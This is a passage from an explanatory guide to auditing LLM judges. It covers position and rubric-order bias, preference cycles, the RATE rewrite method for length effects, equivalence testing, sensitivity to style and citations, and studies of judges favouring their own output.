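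Moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its average score, by as much as 0.77 points on a five-point scale, when a judge scored stories for coherence, surprise, empathy and three other qualities at once. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the score descriptions made almost no difference, but averaging over different orders helped, at least for the strongly biased judges. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, while repeating one order ten times gave 8%. If an auditor can do only a few runs per memo, varying the request is better than repeating it.

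Hassell and colleagues found a similar effect in DeepSeek V4 Flash. Reordering the rubric changed 15.9% of its verdicts, compared with 4.0% for plain repeats, and one item's score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 out of 10. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes safety judges whose verdicts drift when the rubric's wording changes slightly, even though the behaviour they are judging stays the same.

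In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the rating scale so that 1 meant "Excellent" instead of 5, then converted each score back by subtracting it from 6. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. In 34 of the 35 combinations, the judge's scores matched less often between the original and reversed scales than between two runs of the original request.

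On summaries, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 had similar rates of self-agreement after the reversal, at 80.8% and 81.9%. But on plain repeats, Gemma's rate was 97.7% and GPT-5.4's was 86.2%, so the reversal lowered Gemma's by about 17 points and GPT-5.4's by about 4. GPT-5.4 may be less affected by the reversal, but its repeat agreement is below the 90% that Bellibatlu and colleagues require, so noise may be hiding part of the effect.

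Few people would use a reversed scale, and a tired human grader would probably make mistakes with one too. The test shows that the numbers themselves influence these judges, but it can't show which direction gives the better score. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring in both directions and averaging the results.

### Swapping two answers

When a judge compares two memos, the auditor can show them in one order and then in the other. Two statistics describe the result. The *position flip rate* is the share of pairs for which the judge changes its choice. *Position bias* measures whether the changes favour one position:

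position bias = |share of comparisons won by the first position − 0.5|

Suppose the café judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, always names a winner, and changes its choice on 20 pairs. If it picked whichever memo came first in all 20, the first position won 120 of the 200 comparisons, and position bias is 0.10. If it picked whichever memo came first in 10 of those pairs and whichever came second in the other 10, position bias is zero, but the flip rate is still 20%, and the flips could be noise.

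*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest study of these measures. It covers about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers, collected in 118 runs during March and April 2026 on the benchmarks MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. All runs used a temperature of zero. To measure consistency, the researchers repeated each comparison three to five times, with caching off so that the server could not return a stored answer.

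On MT-Bench, the average test-retest reliability was 0.944, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The two most consistent judges were Qwen 3 8B at 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.988, both of which companies use in real products. They also had the largest position biases of all 21 judges, at 0.192 and 0.125, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of 0.002. A judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability and the largest possible position bias.

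The exact size of these biases is less certain. If a judge always names a winner, its position bias can't be more than half its flip rate, as in the café example. But Qwen 3 8B's bias was about the same as its flip rate of 0.189. MT-Bench allows ties, and the formula doesn't specify how to count them. If a tie counts as a loss for the first position, a judge that often declares ties will look biased. Even without the formula, the flip rate shows that order affected the verdicts, because Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict on a repeat but changed 18.9% of its verdicts after a swap. On JudgeBench, whose questions are harder, it changed 36.7% after a swap.

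Flip rates on JudgeBench also rose for other judges, such as Llama 3.3 70B (from 7.7% to 25.3%), but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

If two memos are equally good, a judge that picks at random will change its choice in half of all swaps, and neither answer is wrong. A judge that always breaks ties in favor of the first memo is biased. The auditor can remove the first memo's advantage by running every comparison in both orders and treating a split verdict as a tie.

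Norman and colleagues also measured *verbosity bias*, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for every judge, and they conclude that length matters much less than it did in 2023. They caution that they used a single instruction template and suppressed the models' reasoning.

Even with those limits, the figure is surprisingly low. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, human voters chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable MT-Bench comparisons. Norman and colleagues' judges matched the human votes in 79–85% of cases without ties. Judges that agree with people this often would normally choose the longer answer in most comparisons, either because it was longer or because it was better. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that padding no longer works.

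Norman and colleagues recommend a "minimum viable validation protocol" with five steps:

1. Correct the judge's agreement with human labels for chance.
2. Run every comparison in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the judging at least three times, at temperature zero and with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
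5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The café auditor can carry out all five steps except the first and fourth, which need labels. The limit in the last step is generous, since a judge just inside it could choose the first of two equally good memos nearly 60% of the time.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

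A judge may prefer memo A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits all three choices, whichever memo is best. The simplest measure of this inconsistency is the share of triples of memos that form such a cycle. A judge who chose by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of results are circular.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), two older models compared answers from sets of three AI systems. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were circular on 4–8% of instructions, most often when the three systems were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were circular on 21–23%, not much better than coin tosses. Newer judges don't always do better. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, found circular choices in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

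For a larger set of memos, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend the coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Kendall and Smith introduced for judges who compare things in pairs:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples ÷ largest possible number)

If the judge compares every pair of *n* memos and memo *i* wins *s*ᵢ times, the number of circular triples is

*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − the sum of *s*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − 1)/2 over all the memos

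The largest possible number of circular triples is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 when *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 when it is even. Suppose that, of five memos, A beats all the others, B beats all but A, and C, D and E win once each. There are 10 triples, and the sum is 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 9, which leaves one circular triple. The largest possible number is 5, so ζ is 0.8. The cycle is among the three weakest memos, so it doesn't matter to an owner who wants only the best one.

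Noise and position bias can both cause cycles. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders instead of choosing an order at random, GPT-4-Turbo produced 17–44% fewer cycles. Some cycles remained even where the order made no difference.

Cycles can also arise when a judge switches between several rankings, each consistent on its own. Suppose the café judge gives most weight sometimes to the sums, sometimes to the risks and sometimes to the recommendation. These priorities rank the memos A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B respectively. If each is equally common, the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains some apparently incoherent model preferences this way. The owner could help by stating which criterion matters most. Having the judge compare the memos on each criterion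 separately may also help, though in *Back to Blackwell* (2026) this reduced the number of cycles without eliminating them.

Judges that produce fewer cycles are not always more accurate. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that reasoned step by step before comparing two answers were more accurate but produced more cycles. Scoring each memo separately and ranking the average scores prevents cycles, because numbers have a fixed order. That ranking can still contradict the judge's direct comparisons, and *TrustJudge* (2025) found answers that won a comparison despite having the lower score.

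A ranking without cycles may also change completely from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues check for this by comparing the rankings from separate runs using Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by all pairs. They tested three models on deciding who should get housing help or emergency care first. Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. A judge that put the memos in a new random order for each run and kept to it throughout would have a perfect ζ and an average τ of about zero. A judge that ranked the memos by length would score 1 on both.

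## Changing one feature of the work and measuring the effect

A judge that ranks memos by length can pass every consistency test, so an auditor can catch it only by changing a memo's length. The earlier calculation assumed that someone could add 400 words to a memo without changing anything else. But an audit needs hundreds of pairs of memos that differ only in length, so auditors usually have an AI model write them, and these models rarely change only one feature.

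### Why existing long and short texts mislead

The cheapest approach involves no rewriting at all. The auditor sorts the existing memos into long and short ones and subtracts:

naive effect = average score of long memos − average score of short memos

As in the comparison of the two assistants, this figure mixes length with quality, since people who write long memos may also have done more research. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, show how badly it can mislead. They gave film reviews to a small model that rates how positive a text is and should hardly respond to length. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In later samples, more and more of the long reviews were positive, until all of them were. The naive effect of length changed sharply across samples, although the model stayed the same.

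The naive figure can also hide a real effect. Norman and colleagues' near-zero correlation between length and verdict could do so, because the answers they compared differed in more than length. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested padding directly by having an AI model add redundant sentences to the better of two answers. All five of the 2026 LLM judges they tested penalised the padded answer more often than chance would explain, whereas the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. If judges penalise padding but longer answers tend to contain more of value, the two effects could cancel out in a correlation.

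### Why a single rewrite misleads too

Suppose a student's short memo scores 6.8. The auditor asks an AI model to make it longer and change nothing else, and the long version scores 7.5. Length seems to be worth 0.7 points.

But the model probably also fixed the spelling and smoothed the sentences. To check, the auditor asks the model to make the long version short again. If only the length had changed, the score would return to 6.8. The shortened version scores 7.1, so 0.3 points of the apparent gain came from these other edits.

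Reber and colleagues give a real example using a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train chatbots on the scores. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, which they hadn't asked for, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o then restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the whole gain came from the corrected spelling.

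### The RATE procedure

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. It compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, so that both texts have been through the AI model. For length, the steps are:

1. Label each memo as long or short.
2. Ask the model to rewrite it to the opposite length and change nothing else.
3. Ask the same model to rewrite the result back to the original length.
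4. Have the judge score both rewrites.
5. Subtract the short version's score from the long version's, and average the differences.

In symbols, the effect for a memo that started out short is

*s*(lengthened) − *s*(lengthened, then shortened)

and for one that started out long it is

*s*(shortened, then lengthened) − *s*(shortened)

For the student's memo, this gives 7.5 − 7.1 = 0.4. The calculation doesn't use the original score of 6.8, but that score shows how much the rewriting changed besides length.

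The average effect can differ between short and long memos. Suppose it is 0.4 for 100 short memos and 0.2 for 100 long ones. The overall effect, which weights each average by the number of memos, is then 0.3. An auditor who worries that writers will pad short memos should report the 0.4.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues only about $60. They also print eight randomly chosen forum answers, four of them originally short, with their scores. Lengthening those four raised their scores by 0.029 on average, but the lengthened versions scored only 0.004 higher than the same answers after they were shortened again.

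Four answers are too few to prove much, but one of them, a list of the advantages of solid-state drives, is still wordier than the original after being re-shortened. RATE treats length as having only two values, so it doesn't detect when a text fails to return to its original length, and the auditor should count the words. Suppose the student's memo grew from 300 words to 700. If it then shrank back to 300, the judge added 0.4 points for 400 extra words, or 0.1 per hundred. If it shrank only to 400, the judge added the same 0.4 points for 300 extra words, or about 0.13 per hundred.

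### When the polish cancels out

RATE depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It should fix spelling as often when it shortens a memo as when it lengthens one. The second is that these changes add the same number of points to a long memo as to a short one. The two scores are then

*s*(lengthened) = value of the long version + polish from the first rewrite

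*s*(shortened again) = value of the short version + polish from the second rewrite

Subtracting leaves the effect of length plus the difference between the two amounts of polish. That difference averages zero if both amounts come from the same distribution. Reber and colleagues prove that, under that condition, the estimate is right on average and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts.

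They also tested RATE where the true effect should be close to zero. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much an opening vowel affects a reward model's score. As they added more typos, the naive method and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. This test favours RATE, however, because GPT-4o corrects nearly all typos whether it is adding or removing the opening vowel.

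Length is harder to isolate. A model that lengthens a memo may add an example or a reason, and may remove it when it shortens the memo again. If so, RATE counts the value of the added content as an effect of length.

Each rewrite may also add polish. If the second one does, the short version is better polished than the long one, and 0.4 is too low. To check, the auditor can lengthen the memo once more. If the new long version scores 7.5 like the first, the polish has levelled off. If it scores 7.7, the polish is probably still increasing.

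The second assumption fails if polish matters more in a long memo, which is plausible because clear headings and transitions help a reader more over 700 words than over 300. The table shows two imaginary judges. One adds 0.4 points for length and 0.3 for polish. The other adds 0.1 for length, but adds 0.3 for polish in a short memo and 0.6 in a long one.

| Version of the memo | Polish worth the same at any length | Polish worth twice as much in a long memo |
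|---|---|---|
| Short original | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Lengthened by AI | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Shortened again by AI | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Original padded by hand, with no polish | 7.2 | 6.9 |

The first three scores are the same for both judges, so RATE gives 0.4 for each. For the second judge, that figure is correct for polished memos but four times too high for rough ones. The judges' scores differ only on the fourth version, which a person pads without tidying the prose. Having a person pad 20 or 30 memos this way would show whether the problem is serious.

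Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than the naive method suggested. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. The reward models they tested are older and were trained to output a score, so the result may not hold for today's LLM judges.

### Did the quality really stay the same?

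Even a perfect estimate of 0.4 doesn't prove bias, because the longer memo might deserve the extra points. To find out, the auditor can ask people to compare the two versions.

A small sample of people will usually fail to show a statistically significant difference between two versions even when there is one, so finding none doesn't establish that the versions are equal. *Equivalence testing* requires the auditor to choose a margin in advance, meaning the smallest difference that would matter, and then show that the real difference is smaller. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new version is worse by the margin or more, and the other to rule out that it is better by the margin or more.

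Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to check their edits in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They gave seven LLM judges answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, then altered one surface feature at a time. They padded the answer, made its tone more scholarly, inserted citation markers, or attached a note about details such as its source or how carefully somebody had revised it. For six of the seven kinds of edit, computer science graduate students rated 250 pairs of original and altered answers, with three raters per pair. They used a five-point scale on which 3 meant equal quality, and the margin was 0.30.

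The mean rating for the overall quality of padded answers was 2.94, with a standard deviation of 0.55 across pairs. The standard error is 0.55 ÷ √250, or about 0.035. The mean is almost seven standard errors above the lower limit of 2.70 and more than ten below the upper limit of 3.30, so the padded answers pass easily. Every other edit the students rated also passed.

The judges were less even-handed. Llama 3.1 8B gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. Its average score fell by 1.56 points after a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, by 0.94 after a note linking the author to a disreputable group, by 0.79 after markers that citations were missing, and by 0.57 after a note that no human had reviewed the text. The students' mean ratings of overall quality for these edits were between 2.96 and 2.99. Favourable edits had less effect on Llama's scores. A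 plausible citation raised the average by 0.02 and padding by 0.16, though a statement that somebody had carefully revised the answer raised it by 0.77. GPT-4.1 showed the same asymmetry, but its scores fell less than half as much as Llama's on the unfavourable edits.

Passing the test at a margin of 0.30 would not rule out a real loss of quality as large as the 0.57 points that Llama deducted for unreviewed text. The margin is 7.5% of the distance from 1 to 5, and the same share of the distance from 1 to 10 is about 0.68 points. This conversion is rough because one scale compares two answers and the other grades a single answer. The actual mean of 2.99 is much better evidence against such a loss than a pass at this margin.

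The café auditor therefore needs a margin well below the effect in question. If raters score both versions on the judge's own ten-point scale, a margin of 0.2 would be reasonable for an effect of 0.4. The number of pairs needed is roughly

8.6 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ margin)²

This gives an 80% chance of passing when the versions really are equal. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, the auditor needs about 215 pairs. Halving the margin would require four times as many pairs.

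An average can also hide losses in some pairs and gains in others. In 6.3% of the individual ratings, students judged the padded answer worse overall. Many of the questions had definite answers, which made the responses easier to compare. Advice to a café owner is less clear-cut, so the raters should at least know the trade.

If the judge is an open model, an auditor can also examine its internal activations. Xu, Li and colleagues found that biased inputs shift Llama's activations in characteristic directions. Adding such a shift while the model read an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the model read an altered answer brought the score nearly back to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

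### Tone, formatting and citations

The same kind of editing works for judges that choose between two answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench, a set of 4,504 comparisons that covers 12 types of bias. They began with pairs in which people had preferred one answer. For features of style, an AI model rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. The *bias sensitivity rate* is the share of correct verdicts that this turns into wrong ones:

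bias sensitivity rate = verdicts right before and wrong after ÷ verdicts right before

The overall rate was 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically for judging. Claude was most sensitive to attractive formatting (22.1%), less so to length (11.2%), and hardly at all to citations (3.1%). OpenAI's o4-mini reached 30.5% for length. A judge's accuracy on unaltered pairs predicted its sensitivity poorly. Two reward models were about 83% accurate, but one had a rate of 11.4% and the other 23.3%.

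These rates overstate the loss of accuracy because they count only the verdicts that changed from right to wrong. Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. Prometheus changed 1,251 from right to wrong and 352 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by 20 points.

Some of the reverse flips are probably noise, and others may come from judges that penalize the added feature. Lukassen and colleagues' design deals with both. Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, they subtract the changes that occur on a plain repeat, and they call the remainder bias only if it is clearly above 5 percentage points. They also add padding, citations and emotional tone to the better answer in some tests and to the worse answer in others. If a feature appeared only on worse answers, a judge that penalizes it would look robust,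 or even unusually accurate.

Lukassen and colleagues added fake citations to answers judged by eight "typed decision models", which output a probability for each option instead of writing text. A typical model picked the better answer in 66% of the original pairs. Its accuracy rose to 81% when the worse answer had a fake citation and fell to 41% when the better answer had one. Penalizing these citations may have been sensible, since they were invented and some were implausible, but only a test with real citations could settle that.

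Emotional tone had the largest effect. When an AI model rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 LLM judges were strongly affected too. But the better answer in these pairs was better only in clarity and coherence, and an angry rewrite may be less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's choice while others changed almost none, which suggests that some of them damaged the answer. The rewrites come from an earlier benchmark, CALM. Lukassen and colleagues added no human checks beyond those reported for CALM, and they note that measuring how much of the effect is due to tone would require rewrites that keep clarity fixed.

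Zhou and colleagues checked their rewrites with another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept a pair only if Gemini still agreed with the original human preference, which removed 209 of the 500 pairs used to test for length bias. Some of those rewrites had probably changed the quality of the answers. In other cases, Gemini may itself have been biased toward the longer answer, which is the usual risk with an AI validator.

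### Giving both works the same change

Another way to handle unwanted effects on quality is to make the same change to both works and check whether the judge still prefers the same one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wrapping an answer in quotation marks. This makes the answer look slightly worse, so a lower score could be fair. But if both answers are wrapped, the judge should still prefer the better one.

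reWordBench applies 28 changes to RewardBench, a standard test for reward models in which each item has a right and a wrong choice. The changes include paraphrasing, typos, extra spaces around punctuation, and renaming the variables in computer code. Accuracy fell substantially for models of every size, sometimes to below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The reward model that did best on the original test lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

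In RewardBench's maths problems, the final answer is always in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so it had apparently been choosing partly by format.

Ordinary paraphrasing did less harm. A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves lost 5.0 percentage points on open-ended conversations after paraphrasing, compared with 15.9 for the other changes. They then trained a version to give paraphrases similar scores, by adding a penalty to its training objective:

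error on the original + α × (score of the original − score of the paraphrase)²

A larger α penalizes differences between paraphrases more heavily. With α set to 10, the average loss across all the changes fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but accuracy on the unaltered conversations also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%.

The café auditor can run this test without labels by counting how often the preferred memo changes. But the same instruction may affect the two memos differently. If an AI model paraphrases a rough memo and an elegant one, the rough memo will probably improve more, and a judge that rewards good prose could reasonably switch its preference. Mechanical changes, such as adding extra spaces, carry less of this risk.

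### Random typos with a one-sided effect

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that typos scattered at random can push scores in a particular direction, not just make them more variable. The judges read answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. They decided whether each answer picked one of the two or stayed neutral, and did not grade its quality. The researchers added five kinds of noise, including typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation, to 3,822 answers.

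Adding typos to about 30% of the words in the answers led Llama 3.1 8B to change 240 verdicts from "neutral" to "picks a side" and only 2 the other way. The share of answers it classed as picking a side rose from about 45% to 51%, although the typos did not change any answer's meaning. For GPT-5.4, the counts were 30 and 24, which is consistent with no bias in either direction.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole passage to call it neutral, but may need only one readable fragment to decide that it picks a side. They didn't test this explanation directly. They also didn't have people check that the noisy passages kept their meaning, and they acknowledge that a judge may just match a misspelt name to the option it most resembles.

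The same could happen in grading. Suppose typos make a judge miss the sentence that qualifies a memo's recommendation. The memo would seem more confident than it is, and the judge might consistently score it higher or lower. An auditor should therefore report the average shift in score and the number of flips in each direction, as well as how often the verdict changed.

### When style is part of the quality

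All of these tests assume that some changes don't affect quality. A critic could reply that in prose every change does. "He was old and he was tired" and "He was tired and old" report the same facts but have different rhythms, and a good editor may care about the difference. If the critic is right, a judge that gives two paraphrases different scores may be detecting a real difference in quality rather than showing bias.

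The objection is weak for the café memo. The owner's standard is how well the memo helps with a decision, so wording matters only if it makes the advice harder to understand. Raters can check whether it does.

For a short story, the objection is largely right. Most paraphrase tests are invalid when the quality of the prose counts toward the grade, and the training that Wu and colleagues recommend could make a judge of fiction worse by teaching it to overlook differences in style. RATE can still measure how much a judge rewards long sentences, for example, but the result doesn't show that the judge is wrong to reward them.

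Some changes remain neutral even for a poem, because no reader can see them. Wu and colleagues replace letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". A judge that scores the altered poem differently is responding to something other than the writing. Tests like this are hard to dispute, but they cover only a small part of the biases a judge could have.

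For visible changes, the auditor can compare the change in the judge's score with the change in readers' scores, instead of expecting the judge's score to stay the same. Suppose readers score the longer version of a story 0.1 points lower on average, while the judge scores it 0.4 points higher. The judge then favors the extra length by 0.5 points relative to those readers. This figure depends on which readers are chosen. Diederich, French and Carlton's 53 graders fell into five schools of thought, and a judge could match one school closely while differing from another by a full point.

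## Testing whether the grader favours an author or source

Readers may disagree about style, but the café owner has decided to give no credit for who wrote the memo. A judge is most likely to break that rule when it is also one of the writers, as when a developer uses the same model to produce and score text. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to score its own output higher than equally good output from others.

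In an invented example, the café judge scores a batch of memos with no names on them. Its own memos average 7.1 and another model's average 6.6. This doesn't show self-preference, because the judge's memos may be better. In the terms of the earlier model,

gap = (average quality of its own memos − average quality of the others) + self-preference + leftover noise

The auditor could measure length bias by lengthening a memo. Bias toward an author is harder to measure, because nobody can change who wrote a memo without changing its words. The auditor has to hold quality equal in some other way, or change only the name on the memo.

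### Deserved and undeserved votes

When a task has an answer key, the key shows which of two answers is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used problems of this kind in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Eleven open models acted as judges, each comparing its own answers with those of seven other models. Each pair was shown in both orders, with the models' names hidden. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, a judge's vote for its own answer was deserved if that answer was the correct one and undeserved if it was not.

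Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on the maths problems tested, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases.

A judge can be right in most of the cases where it picks its own answer and still usually pick that answer when it is wrong, because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's in 1,000 pairs, each with one correct answer. Its own answer is correct in 960 pairs, and it picks that answer in 950 of them. It also picks its own answer in 34 of the 40 pairs where that answer is wrong. So 96.5% of its 984 picks of its own answer are correct, but it picks 85% of its own wrong answers. An auditor should report both percentages, since the judge would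 look fair from the first alone and badly biased from the second.

The café auditor could use this method on the sums. If the judge's own memo gets the break-even point wrong and a rival memo gets it right, the auditor can ask the judge which calculation is better. The answer would not show whether the judge favours its own recommendations. Chen and colleagues expect the pattern to persist in subjective work because they think its causes lie in the model rather than the task, but they didn't test this.

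### Comparing equally bad answers

The 86% may not be self-preference at all. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to mark it, and would then accept the same mistake from anybody. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two explanations with a matched-answer baseline:

1. Find problems on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference answer, R.
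2. For each problem, find another model whose answer is also worse than R.
3. Have the judge compare its own answer with R, and separately compare the other model's answer with R.
4. Subtract one probability from the other and average over all the problems.

In symbols,

self-preference = Pr(judge picks its own bad answer over R) − Pr(judge picks the other model's bad answer over R)

Suppose the café judge picks its own inferior memo over a better one 45% of the time, and another model's inferior memo over the same better one 40% of the time. Then only 5 percentage points of the 45% are self-preference, and the other 40 are poor judgment.

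Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, with about 37,000 comparisons. On maths problems, Gemma 2 9B picked its own wrong answer 40.8% of the time, but it picked other models' wrong answers slightly more often, so its self-preference was −1.6 points. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it picked its own inferior answer 43.5% of the time, which was 22.9 points higher than its rate for other models' inferior answers.

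In the study's main result, the baseline accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The introduction and conclusion state this correctly, but the abstract attaches the 89.6% to the results that remain statistically significant, as if that share of the self-preference had survived the new test. The detailed results support the correct reading, with an average reduction of about 93% across 54 combinations of judge and task. Some self-preference remains statistically significant in 28 of the 54.

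The 10.4% average combines opposite results, so it is not a suitable correction for a particular judge. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries 22.8 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. Results like this offset those of judges that clearly favour themselves.

The baseline also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason step by step before voting. Chen and colleagues found that judges backed their own mistakes less often when they did this. When Roytburg and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, the raw rate at which the model backed its own mistakes fell only slightly, from 49.7% to 46.6%, while the excess over the baseline rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points. The figures without reasoning come from only 29 examples, but results for other models were also mixed.

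One weakness of the method for open-ended work is that two memos that are both worse than a third, R, may not be equally bad, whereas two wrong answers to a maths problem are both simply wrong. If the judge's own memo is only slightly worse than R and the other model's is much worse, a fair judge will pick its own more often. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and, as a partial check, show that judges and the models matched with them beat the reference answers at similar rates overall.

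The other weakness is that somebody has to decide which memos are worse than R. For subjective tasks such as AlpacaEval, three other AI models decided by majority vote, so the test of one grader relied on three others. A café auditor could use a panel of people who know the trade, but their tastes would then affect the result.

### Choosing story ingredients instead of writing stories

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for an answer key by having models choose from a list of story constraints instead of writing something. The list had 200 ready-made constraints, each a single sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models, eight of them from 2026, each picked 20 as the most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, which produced 300 selections.

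The models wrote none of the sentences, so a judge could not recognise its own phrasing. The selections still differed between models. A simple classifier identified the right model from the constraints in a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The same ten models then judged all 300 selections without labels, three times each, making 9,000 gradings. They scored originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (whether the elements depend on one another), each from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the rest. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower.

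Nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly, so much of Kimi's apparent bias was probably good judgment. To allow for this across all the judges, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model:

score = overall average + judge's generosity + quality of the selecting model's work + β × (1 if the judge made the selection, otherwise 0) + noise

Their version also allows for differences between individual selections. β is self-preference, the points a judge adds to its own work beyond what its usual generosity and the other judges' scores would predict. If other judges also scored the café judge's memos 0.5 points above the rival's, β would be about zero. The method treats any taste the judges share as quality, so it cannot detect a preference common to all of them.

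With all ten judges, β was +0.18 and statistically significant. But two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, used two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion. Such judges distort β because a judge that gives everything a 6 also gives its own weak selections a 6, which looks like favouritism when other judges give them a 4. Without these two judges, β was +0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

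Removing judges after seeing their scores is open to suspicion, so Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let the size of self-preference vary by judge. The average was still +0.18 but was no longer significant, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44. This doesn't rule out self-preference. The judges also differed a good deal, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.41 points. A particular judge could therefore favour or penalise its own selections even if the average is zero, so an auditor needs to test the judge that will do the grading.

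The result is also weak evidence about self-preference in prose, because the experiment removed each model's own wording. One proposed cause of self-preference is that models favour text whose wording they find predictable, and their own text is especially predictable to them. Chae and colleagues argue that this effect should have appeared in their experiment, since each model made characteristic choices that it should have found familiar. But a familiar combination of ready-made sentences is a much weaker cue than familiar wording.

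### Swapping only the label

To test the effect of a name, an auditor can keep every word of the memo and change only the stated author. Suppose the café judge scores one memo three ways, with these results averaged over many runs:

| Label on the memo | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1 |
| "Your own memo" | 7.3 |
| "Another model's memo" | 6.9 |

The memo scores 7.1 without a label, 7.3 when labelled as the judge's own work and 6.9 when labelled as another model's. The judge therefore inflates the score by 0.2 points under its own label and deflates it by 0.2 under the other. Without the unlabelled score, the 0.4-point gap between the labels could be all inflation, all deflation or a mix. The difference matters to an owner who reads only memos that score 7 or more, because this memo passes without a label but fails when labelled as another model's.

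With the same noise as in the earlier examples (a standard deviation of 0.5), the auditor needs about 12 runs per label to distinguish 0.4 from noise and about 48 to distinguish 0.2.

Chae and colleagues ran this test on the story selections. For each of ten judges, they found 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally without knowing who made them. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge then graded every selection three times labelled only as "your own selection" and three times labelled only as "another language model", so half the labels were false. This made 4,800 gradings in total. Naming the models would have mixed self-preference with the effect of reputation. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them.

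Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than the same selections labelled as another model's. The true author made almost no difference (0.02 points), as expected after matching. The label mattered more for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53) than for coherence (0.29).

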